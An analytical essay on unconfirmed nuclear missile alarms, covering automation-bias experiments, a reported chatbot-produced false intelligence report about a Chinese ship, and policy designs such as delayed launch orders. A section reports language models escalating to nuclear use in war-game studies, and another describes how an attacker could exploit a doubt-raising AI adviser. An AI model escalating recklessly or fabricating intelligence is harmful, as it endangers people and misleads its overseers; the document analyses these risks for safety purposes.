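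The record contains no true warnings, so it can't show how many the same officers would have dismissed. Petrov's main argument would also have been a reason to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles, such as a strike on the Soviet leadership or an unauthorised launch. Suppose that one in five real attacks would start with so few, and that nine in ten false alarms would look that small. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 4.5. That lowers the probability after a satellite alarm from 0.1 to about 0.02 per cent in the peacetime example, but only from 91 to 69 per cent in the severe crisis. September 1983 was tense, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, so Petrov's argument may have been weaker than it looks in hindsight. His distrust of a new satellite system was probably at least as important.

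### Experiments with machine advice

Psychologists study two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It might lead an officer to pass on a false alarm or overlook a real attack that the software missed. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, which might lead an officer to dismiss a true alarm.

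*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on national security decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were representative in seven countries and came only from cities in China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to decide.

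After their first answer in each round, participants usually received advice that they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. For comparison, they got no advice in a ninth of the rounds.

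People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among people with the strongest backgrounds in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's knowledge questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale included few people.

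In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
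|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch although the AI advice was right, as a share of easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows appear to describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is based on roughly the total number of rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice, good or bad, so about half of those rounds probably involved good advice that could not have misled anyone. The 8.3 per cent, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, is the better guide to what happens when the machine is wrong.

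Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion. Their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice looks doubtful, because they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. Anyone who was right from the start and heard the AI agree therefore seems to count as having rejected good advice. If about half of the 516 rounds involved good advice, the cadets "rejected" it roughly nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who scored 77 per cent in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

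The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though it may have several causes. The public got 52 per cent of answers right in practice, where guessing would get 50, which suggests that many of them could not do the task and so had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also knew more about AI, took the test three years after the public and were volunteers (45 per cent of those invited from their class took part). Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but do not claim to have proved it.

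An officer judging a missile alarm would be in a harder position than the cadets, who had a picture of the aircraft and could check the advice themselves. The officer may have only a program's conclusion. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this as a key risk of neural networks, since operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong decision. The experiment also didn't test what people do when software fails to flag a real threat. Its advice was wrong half the time, far more often than anyone would accept from a missile-warning system.

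More reliable advice could make people worse at catching the remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was an AI or a person. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

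### Time, rank, training and past alarms

Time pressure makes people fall back on whatever they would do without further thought. A shorter deadline therefore lets more false alarms through if the procedure is to pass an alarm on unless someone objects, and leads to more missed attacks if the procedure is to hold it until someone confirms it. Kahn and colleagues argue that when an organisation instructs staff through its standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, commanders are responsible for the resulting mistakes, and training individual operators to be sceptical would do little to prevent them.

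People under stress can also turn correct data into a false alarm, the reverse of what Petrov did. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so the crew already expected an attack.

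Researchers know less about how rank affects these judgments. Most of the evidence comes from cadets and the general public, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers. Senior officers have more experience and more authority to reject an alarm, but they are also further from the sensors, and juniors may hesitate to contradict them. At Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported a real attack and headquarters dismissed their report. Lower-ranking officers have a personal reason to pass doubtful alarms upwards, because following the rules and forwarding a false alarm is unlikely to end their careers, while holding back a true one could be catastrophic. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log during the alarm.

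Training can help people distinguish real alarms from false ones, but it can also just make them more inclined to accept or reject any alarm. If every simulated attack in an exercise programme is "real", crews learn to respond to alarms but not to doubt them. They also need exercises with faulty sensors and misleading displays, and they should not know beforehand which kind of exercise they are getting. Instructors would have to score both missed attacks and accepted false alarms, because a crew that rejected every alarm would do very well in a course made up only of false ones.

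A series of false alarms normally makes people slower to react to the next one. In May 1973 Israel called up reserves after signs that Egypt might attack, but no attack came. That autumn, Israeli intelligence chiefs believed until almost the last moment that a similar Egyptian build-up was an exercise, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The false alarm in May was only one of several reasons for that failure. Losing some trust in a source after a false alarm is reasonable, because the alarm is evidence that the source is less reliable than people thought. The danger is that people will also distrust sources that didn't cause the error, or remain distrustful after engineers have fixed the fault.

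Standing procedures can cancel out the effect of a recent false alarm. In June 1980, they led American bomber crews to start their engines for the second time in a week.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN on 18 September that an AI error had reached American forces during that year's war with Iran. An intelligence report that circulated across the military in the spring falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

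According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, which retells CNN's account, the error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepted signals with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military.

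Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it. They called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious confrontation but might not have led to fighting.

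All of this depends on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. The officials who stopped the operation remain unnamed, and what made them look again has not been disclosed.

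Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) describes a mistake that involved a person from the start, although its headline blames AI. The analyst chose the question for the chatbot and apparently did not check its conclusion against the manifest. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding, which made the mistake harder to notice because it reached commanders in the format of an ordinary report. Like an officer who sees only a fused score, they could not tell how weak the evidence was.

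The war probably made the claim easier to believe. Iran's nuclear programme was a central concern for the United States, and a shipment of components would have fitted what officers already feared. Their prior was high, so they may have needed little evidence. They might have questioned a false report more if it had nothing to do with the war.

CNN's sources described pressures that could produce similar errors. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, they thought the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to work faster, and one said false AI output had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials said there was no single standard for checking such output. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That is plausible but hard to reconcile with the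 West Point results, in which cadets in their early twenties did fairly well, though they knew they were taking a test and could check the answers at a glance. Clark (2025), a statistician and former intelligence officer in American special operations units, had warned about excessive trust in AI in *The Dangers of Overreliance* a year before the disclosure.

The case supports the claim that a person will catch the error, but people caught this one only after aircraft had taken off. The ship was moving slowly, and commanders could have delayed the boarding for hours with little harm. In a missile alarm, the officials would have had only minutes to find the original intelligence, read it and persuade commanders.

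Another check failed in the same war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children in late February. An intelligence analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note was missed, and the military's computer systems did not exchange the necessary data. It isn't clear that AI caused the mistake.

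### The Hawaii alert of 2018

People can also start a false alarm when every sensor is working. At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Television and radio stations carried the warning too. Relations between the United States and North Korea were very tense at the time, and many people believed it.

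Investigators from the US Federal Communications Commission traced the alert to an unannounced drill that a night supervisor at the state's emergency agency had decided to run during a change of shift. He telephoned the day staff, pretending to be from the military's Pacific headquarters, and played a recording. It included the word "exercise" several times but also, contrary to the standard script, the sentence "This is not a drill." All the officers on duty understood that it was a test except one, who selected the live alert.

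The software prompted the officer to confirm his choice, and he clicked "yes". The prompt could have caught an accidental click but not a mistaken belief, because the same person answered it with no new information. The agency didn't require a second officer to approve live alerts until afterwards.

State officials learned from the military within about three minutes that there was no missile. The agency, whose staff had rehearsed only the warning, still took 38 minutes to get a correction to people's phones, mainly because it had no message ready for cancelling a false alarm.

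The alert went to the public and was separate from the chain that informs the president, whose officers had their own satellite and radar data. The cause still resembled that of November 1979, when test data appeared on live warning screens. The drill was so convincing because the supervisor departed from the script. A rule that lets people depart from procedure when they doubt an alarm doesn't guarantee that they will do so only to be more cautious. In this case, an automatic comparison with the military's sensors, which had detected nothing, might have done better than the officer.

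### Language models in war games

Researchers have also studied how AI itself behaves in a nuclear crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of eight imaginary countries and choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

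Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer version in early 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Gemini model. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The stakes were imaginary and every scenario was designed as a crisis, so the 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of what a government using these models would do.

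In both studies, the models read descriptions of what the other side had done and chose how to respond, whereas a program that checks an alarm has to work out from infrared or radar data whether anything has happened. A model's recklessness or caution in Payne's games therefore doesn't show how well it can tell a missile plume from sunlight on clouds. The games are more relevant to a system that advises leaders, such as the one Sankaran proposed for arguing that an alarm is false. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining, while humans still make launch decisions. If a president with ten minutes left asked a language model what to do about an unconfirmed alarm, GPT-5.2's response to deadlines would be a good reason to distrust the answer.

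## Design choices for an alarm that cannot be confirmed

People also judge alarms less well under a deadline, so several proposals for unconfirmed alarms would remove the deadline. Others would supply more evidence or limit what anyone may do without it. The proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same alarm.

### Five missiles and twelve minutes

Suppose an American infrared satellite reports five missiles rising from the sea 3,000 km off the coast. On a least-energy path they would land 15 minutes after launch. The report reaches the command centre three minutes after launch, leaving twelve minutes. By the earlier simplified calculation, a coastal radar near the target should be able to detect the missiles at about this point, but it has stopped sending data and nobody knows why. Tension has been rising. If the radar's failure is unrelated to an attack, the chance of an attack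 given the satellite alarm is 9 per cent, as in the earlier example with prior odds of 1 in 100,000.

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write in *Prove It Before You Use It* that American planners allow at least five minutes for the launch sequence. If the report arrives 12 minutes before the expected impact, a president who wants the silo missiles to leave before the warheads arrive must therefore give the order within seven minutes. If staff need three of those minutes to assess the alarm and connect the president, four remain for the briefing and the decision.

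Five missiles with six warheads each could destroy at most 30 of the roughly 400 American silo missiles. In this case, the pressure to launch would come mainly from fear for the president and the command system. An attack with hundreds of missiles would create much more pressure, so proposals to wait are easier to defend in this example than in some others.

| Design | At minute 7 | From minute 12 | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
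|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second source, no launch | No launch unless another type of sensor reports the missiles | Leaders decide after explosions, or stand down | Launching on one sensor's false alarm | Losing weapons or leaders before retaliating |
| AI that can only raise doubt | The president may have a specific reason to doubt the alarm | Same as today | Launching on a false alarm | Dismissing a real attack |
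| Delayed order | The president can order a strike for some hours later | The president cancels, changes or confirms the order | Launching on a false alarm and failing to answer a real attack | A mistaken strike because a cancellation did not arrive |
| No launch under attack | No decision about missiles is due | Surviving leaders decide | Launching on any false alarm | Losing weapons or leaders before retaliating |
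| More sensors with separate verdicts | The president hears what each sensor has and has not detected | Same as today | Both, if the sensors' errors are independent | More false alarms from single sensors |

### Requiring a second source

Under the strictest rule, an alarm from one type of sensor could never justify a launch. Staff would spend the first three minutes looking for a substitute, such as another radar with an overlapping view. The president would join at minute 3 and learn that no launch was possible unless the substitute detected the missiles. Without that detection, minute 7 would pass with no launch, and any incoming missiles would explode at minute 12.

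A rule against launching on an unconfirmed alarm would prevent a war if the alarm was false, but if the attack was real, the country would have to ride it out, whatever its general policy. An enemy could therefore remove the option of early launch by destroying a radar, which would make radars more attractive targets. Drones have proved capable of at least damaging them. The rule depends on enough weapons and commanders surviving to retaliate, so that an enemy would gain little from destroying a radar.

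A looser rule would require different evidence for different steps. Hays describes agreement between independent sources as a requirement of the American system, but he also thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Under such a rule, one source could justify reversible steps, such as moving the president or sending bombers into the air, while a missile launch would require two. The public documents do not show a binding American rule of this kind.

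Few, if any, governments or well-known analysts appear to support the strict version. Critics of early launch usually want to drop it altogether, while its defenders want the president to keep every option. The president could also waive the rule during the alarm unless the launch procedure enforced it. But if a machine enforced the rule, a faulty interlock could block a launch even when both sensors had detected the attack.

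### Letting AI raise doubt but never the alarm level

Sankaran's proposed adviser, which would argue that an alarm was false, suggests a more general rule. Software could lower the alarm level or attach a reason for doubt, but it could never raise the level or supply a missing confirmation.

In the example, the program would start at minute 0 with the satellite recording, the position of the sun, launch notices and the maintenance log of the dead radar. By minute 1 it might report that the bright spots lay where sunlight would reflect from high cloud towards the satellite. Officers would have two minutes to check this before the president joined, and could then give a specific reason for waiting. If the program found nothing, it would report nothing, and the conference would continue as it does now.

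But the program's silence would also be evidence. Suppose the program raises a doubt about 80 per cent of false alarms and 2 per cent of real attacks. A doubt then divides the odds of an attack by 40, which lowers the probability from 9 to about 0.2 per cent. Silence multiplies the odds by 4.9 (98 per cent divided by 20 per cent), which raises the probability from 9 to about 33 per cent. The increase would be larger if the program were better at spotting false alarms. The rule can control what the program displays, but a well-informed officer could still infer from its silence that an attack is more likely.

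An attacker who understood the program could also use it to suppress a true warning. He might launch when the sun was in the right place, or announce a space launch from the same area. If such tricks led the program to label half of all real attacks doubtful, that label would lower the probability of a real attack only from 9 to about 6 per cent. Officers who did not know about the tricks would still believe it was 0.2 per cent.

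Falcone's team expect a major nuclear power to hide real missiles, to shorten the time for a response, and a weaker state or terrorist group to fake an attack, to provoke a war. A program that only raises doubt helps against faked attacks but gives an enemy hiding real missiles a new target. Falcone's team also point out that real attacks are so rare that software will usually be right when it reports "no attack", which may lead officers to think it is more accurate than it is. This is a particular problem for a program whose only job is to report "no attack".

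The damage from wrongly doubting a real warning depends on which responses the doubt would block. If it blocked only missile launches, the president could still leave Washington and the bombers could still take off. A country with submarines at sea would lose the chance to launch early but could retaliate later. If doubt also blocked the president's departure and the bombers' takeoff, a single successful deception could leave the president in Washington and the bombers on the ground.

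Sankaran supports such an adviser partly because the present system leaves leaders so little to do. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the decision-maker's role shrinks to endorsing what the sensors and communication systems report. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* expects most nuclear-armed states to avoid further automation of early warning, except where people and machines work together to reduce false alarms.

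In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin considers AI less risky if the rest of the system can work without it, people have time to review its output, and there is a clear way to tell whether it was right. An adviser that only raises doubt meets the first condition, because officers could switch it off and return to the existing procedure. With seven minutes left, they would have little time to review its output. It could meet the third condition when it identifies sunlight or a spent rocket body, but not when it judges whether an enemy intends to attack.

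Lin also thinks that an AI given all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise data of November 1979 for a real attack. A program meant to check the warning system therefore needs information from outside that system.

### Orders that take effect later

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) argues that limiting the president to launching now or doing nothing could lead to disaster in two ways. The president may launch when there is no attack, or fail to respond when there is one. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and was later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says he has watched many exercises and thinks a president is very likely to be uncertain in the vital minutes. He proposes a third option, which he calls "decide under attack".

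In the example, the president could order a response at minute 7 that would begin a few hours later. Submarines, surviving silo missiles and any bombers that had already taken off would carry it out. If minute 12 passed without an explosion, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and the president survived, he or she could adapt the response to what had happened. If the president died, the forces would carry out the order as given.

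Falcone's team adopted the idea in 2023 and applied it to hacked or mistaken warning software. They propose delaying the response until there is more evidence, such as agreement from additional sensors or confirmation that weapons have landed. The president could also prepare only some of the forces, for example, keeping bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. A warning operator could report an alarm quickly and keep checking it, without fearing that a correction would come too late.

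The two proposals differ over immediate launch. Winnefeld would keep it for cases in which the president was certain of an attack. Falcone's team want to replace it because they think having the option pressures the president to use it. In this example, a frightened adviser who put the prior odds at 1 in 1,000 would think an attack 91 per cent likely and might call that certainty. Under Winnefeld's proposal, that adviser could still argue for launching at minute 7.

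A delayed order is safe only if the president can reliably cancel it. Winnefeld argues that a mistaken strike would require a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the president's incapacity with no successor available. He calls the odds minuscule, which would be reasonable if these events were unrelated. But Falcone's team acknowledge that an enemy could fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications. They reply that the delay would leave time to send the cancellation by another route, and that most routes would still work because no real attack had destroyed them.

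This is a good reply, but the cancellation must reach every unit that received the order. If each of eight submarines has a 1 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that at least one misses it is about 8 per cent. Repeating the message for several hours should greatly reduce this risk, unless a submarine's receiver is faulty.

Presidents might also give a delayed order more readily than an immediate one because they expect to be able to cancel it. Suppose a president would order an immediate launch on 1 per cent of serious false alarms but a delayed launch on 50 per cent of them. The delayed option would then cause fewer mistaken strikes only if cancellation failed less than 2 per cent of the time.

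An important design choice is what the forces do if they receive no further message. A lost message can start a war if they strike unless someone cancels, or prevent retaliation if they wait for a second message confirming the explosions. Winnefeld would have them strike unless someone cancels, which makes his proposal partly fail-deadly, though he stresses that it differs from Russia's Perimeter because the president must first give an order. Falcone's team would require more evidence and let the president cancel, but they do not explain who would judge the evidence if the president were dead.

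Britain's letters of last resort face the same problem. According to Hays, there is no public sign that American submarines carry similar instructions.

Waiting for proof of an explosion also requires sensors that can provide it. Hays warns that modernisation of the American detectors has lagged behind that of the rest of the warning system. Hayes reports that SI 534-16 requires officers to assess every nuclear explosion separately, even if they have already judged earlier ones to be part of an attack. This rule would be a useful safeguard for a delayed order, because a single explosion could be an accident.

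Winnefeld answers two other objections. The first is that bombers already provide a delayed response, since they can turn back. He replies that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert, and may not survive or stay in contact. The second is that a delayed response makes silo missiles unnecessary, because an attack would probably destroy them. He would keep the missiles for immediate launch and as insurance against a technical fault in the other weapons.

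### Giving up launch under attack

A government could go further and rule out launching between a warning and the first explosions. Staff would use all twelve minutes to move the president and a successor to separate places, get aircraft off the ground and test their communications with the submarines. Someone would still investigate the alarm, but without a deadline. After minute 12, leaders would have much better evidence and would either stand down or decide on a response.

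Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020) calls for this change and for an end to the option of using nuclear weapons first. Blair recognises that waiting is safe only if the command system survives, so he wants the United States to build one that can keep working long enough to direct retaliation. Fred Iklé, a former senior Pentagon official whom Sankaran quotes, said that anyone who claimed to have a totally reliable and safe launch-on-warning posture was "a fool".

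Falcone's team say that the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. They argue that this reason has weakened. Simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that hundreds of the missiles would survive a first strike. Another analysis they cite found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos.

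Defenders of the option can accept these figures and still worry that an attack would leave no one able to order retaliation. In the example, five missiles could not destroy the American arsenal but might kill the president. Winnefeld notes that if the president died before giving an order, getting a valid one from a successor would be very difficult. Blair proposes fixing the command system, but that would take years, and until then an enemy might doubt that anyone could give the order.

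A second argument for keeping the option is deterrence. If Washington gave up its deliberate ambiguity and promised to wait, an enemy could plan to destroy every silo missile before launch. The argument is weaker because American submarines could still destroy that enemy. But Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI combined with better sensors might one day help an enemy find the submarines, which would make relying on them riskier.

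Lin also connects this debate to the risks of AI in warning systems, because a program's wrong verdict is most dangerous when a country must launch vulnerable missiles quickly. Getting rid of silo missiles would reduce that danger, whatever the quality of the country's software. He takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

Leaders who wait for an explosion before retaliating can still make mistakes. An explosion proves that a nuclear weapon went off, but not who sent it or whether the launch was authorised. Five missiles from a submarine could raise these questions if two hostile countries had submarines in the same ocean. But leaders who had given up early launch would have hours or days to answer them.

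I think the argument for waiting is strongest for a small alarm like this one, because launching early would save few missiles. The argument is less clear for an attack large enough to destroy both most of the silos and the command system, and the debate over launch under attack is about attacks of that size.

### More sensors with separate verdicts

With more sensors, losing one radar would be less likely to leave an alarm unconfirmed. In the example, low-orbit satellites might track the missiles after their engines stopped, and a second radar might detect the missiles at minute 1 or 2. By minute 3, the president could hear that the first satellite and two other sensors had detected five objects, or that no other sensor had detected anything.

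The United States is moving in this direction. General John Hyten, the former head of Strategic Command, called the large SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". Hays describes newer programmes that will place more sensors in several kinds of orbit, including tracking satellites from the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon office that builds networks of smaller spacecraft. NTI lists greater confidence in warnings as one possible benefit of new commercial technology.

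A rule that accepts confirmation from any two sensors becomes much weaker as sensors are added, unless someone adjusts it. In the earlier example, two sensors with independent errors would both raise a false alarm in the same ten-minute period about once in 1,900 years. With 20 such sensors there are 190 possible pairs, so at least two would raise false alarms together about once in ten years. Individual sensors would also raise about 100 false alarms a year in total.

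The solution is to count the sensors that should have detected the missiles but did not. Two reports from a group of 20 sensors mean little if the other 18 are working and have a clear view. Officers can see this only if the display shows each sensor's result separately. Hays looks forward to AI that would combine scattered American and allied sensors into a single system. This could detect missiles sooner and reduce false alarms, but it might hide which sensors detected nothing.

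Hays also raises the apparently unsolved problem of how much weight to give data from sensors that are not certified for nuclear warning. SBIRS is certified, meaning that it has passed a formal process intended to show that it will work as expected even under attack, but many of the newer sensors are not. Officers would know that a report from one of these sensors was evidence, but not what likelihood ratio to give it. Ignoring the uncertified sensors would lose a possible replacement for the lost radar, while trusting them as much as SBIRS could lead officers to treat a false alarm as confirmed.

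Dispersing satellites in orbit also achieves little if they all depend on one ground station. According to Hayes, SI 534-16 describes a useful alternative. In 2011, army units in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received data directly from up to three of the older warning satellites, without waiting for the control station in Colorado. A similar arrangement for strategic warning could preserve a separate reading if the main station failed, but it would also create more places where an operator could misread data or an intruder could alter them.

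New sensors are the only design choice here that could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks without changing the launch policy. But they are slow to build, and a nuclear explosion in space could disable even a large low-orbit network all at once.

### Agreements between governments

Other governments could help with some unconfirmed alarms, most simply by announcing launches beforehand. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia inherited the agreement. India and Pakistan signed a notification agreement in 2005, and China and Russia signed one in 2009.

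If Russia had announced a test of five missiles from that part of the ocean, an officer could find the notice at minute 0 and compare it with the satellite data. The impact area listed in the notice would be particularly useful, since missiles heading for an empty part of the sea are unlikely to be an attack. But an attacker could send a false notice, and a true one doesn't help if it never reaches the warning crew, as happened with Norway's in 1995.

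The president could ask the Russian leader directly over the hotline that has linked Washington and Moscow since 1963. At minute 5, a Russian denial would be weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny launching. An admission that a submarine crew had launched without permission would be much more informative, especially if Russia also provided the missiles' targets. The hotline would also be useful after minute 12, when leaders could explain a false alarm or stop an accident from becoming a war.

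A 1971 agreement already requires the two countries to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, in circumstances that could create a risk of nuclear war. An American officer facing five unexplained missiles and a dead radar would have both reasons to call.

A permanent exchange of warning data would be faster than a call. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share information about missile and space launches. The plan followed the example of a temporary centre in Colorado, where American and Russian officers had sat together around New Year 2000 in case computer date errors caused a false alarm. The permanent centre never opened, first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability and later because relations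 deteriorated.

If the centre had existed, Russian officers there might have reported at minute 1 whether their own sensors had detected the five missiles. If the United States suspected Russia of launching them, it would have had good reason to doubt the answer. The data would have been more persuasive if the missiles seemed to come from another country, or if Russia had sent the centre a continuous feed for years and would have had to falsify it at short notice. The centre would also have given Russia a source of satellite warning in 2015, when it apparently had none of its own.

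Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures. He points out that SI 534-16 uses terms unknown to America's adversaries and, in many cases, its allies, so officers have no common vocabulary for discussing an alarm. He calls sharing a "necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting what he regards as a legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war.

In the example, Russia might detect American bombers taking off at minute 4. If Russia knew that this was a standard response to an unresolved alarm, it would have less reason to treat the takeoff as preparation for a first strike. But disclosing these procedures could help an enemy learn how to delay or evade a warning. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping alarm thresholds and backup routes secret while explaining what each type of conference and alert means. Hayes adds that anyone can already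 fill many of the gaps in the redacted instruction from public sources.

Governments could also promise not to attack each other's warning systems. There are partial precedents. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. Until it expired in February 2026, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, banned interference with the satellites and other means each side used to verify compliance.

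Such a pledge would be easier to check than a limit on AI, because a destroyed radar is visible from space. But a country at war might break the pledge to stop a radar from helping conventional missile defences. An agreement among nuclear powers would not have bound Ukraine or Iran, which attacked such radars in 2024 and 2026.

A pledge could also make a dead radar more alarming. In the earlier outage example, the radar had a one-in-ten chance of being out of action in a conventional war, and the likelihood ratio was 5. If a pledge reduced that chance to one in 1,000, but an enemy planning a nuclear strike ignored it, the ratio would rise to 500. Officers would face far fewer alarms with the radar out of action, but each one would be stronger evidence of a nuclear attack.

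### What a fail-safe review examines

Governments can look for many of these weaknesses on their own. A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodically repeated examination of how to keep nuclear weapons and related systems safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress ordered the first US review in about 30 years. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* explains that the 2022 defence authorisation act required the defence secretary to commission an independent review of safety, security and reliability. According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

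In the twelve-minute example, a review could start by switching off the radar feed during an exercise. Reviewers could check whether the software marked the alarm as unconfirmed, whether officers found out why the radar was silent, and whether the president heard about it before minute 7. They could also trace the satellite and radar data to look for shared computers or relay stations, and test whether a cancellation reached every submarine.

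On 17 September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams makes the case in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgement was central to decisions and that engineers could adequately test new technology. Williams thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions.

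Williams also wants governments to examine AI outside the command system, because AI that analyses intelligence or assesses an enemy's intentions could affect how leaders interpret a warning even if no AI touches the warning system. In the example, a false intelligence report could raise the prior before the satellite detected anything. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern that AI across the nuclear system and beyond may give leaders false confidence in what they know. Few people have the combined expertise that reviewers would need, since Williams says the builders of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

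These reviews appeal mainly because a government can carry one out without an agreement or foreign inspectors. The European Leadership Network's *nuclear failsafe review* recommends them for this reason at a time when many measures between states are blocked. NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, a list that does not include Russia, Israel or North Korea.

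Supporters still want governments to act together. The European Leadership Network (2025) urged France and Britain to set an example because American interest in reducing nuclear risks was uncertain, but conceded that Russia and China might not reciprocate. A February 2026 statement from the European Leadership Network (2026) asked the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT to consider jointly endorsing fail-safe measures around that year's treaty conference.

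Secrecy limits how much a review can help other countries. A government can hardly publish a list of ways to blind its warning system, so those countries may never know what the reviewers found or whether anyone fixed the problems. The government's own officers would still benefit if the review led to a display that distinguished a radar that had failed from one that had detected nothing.
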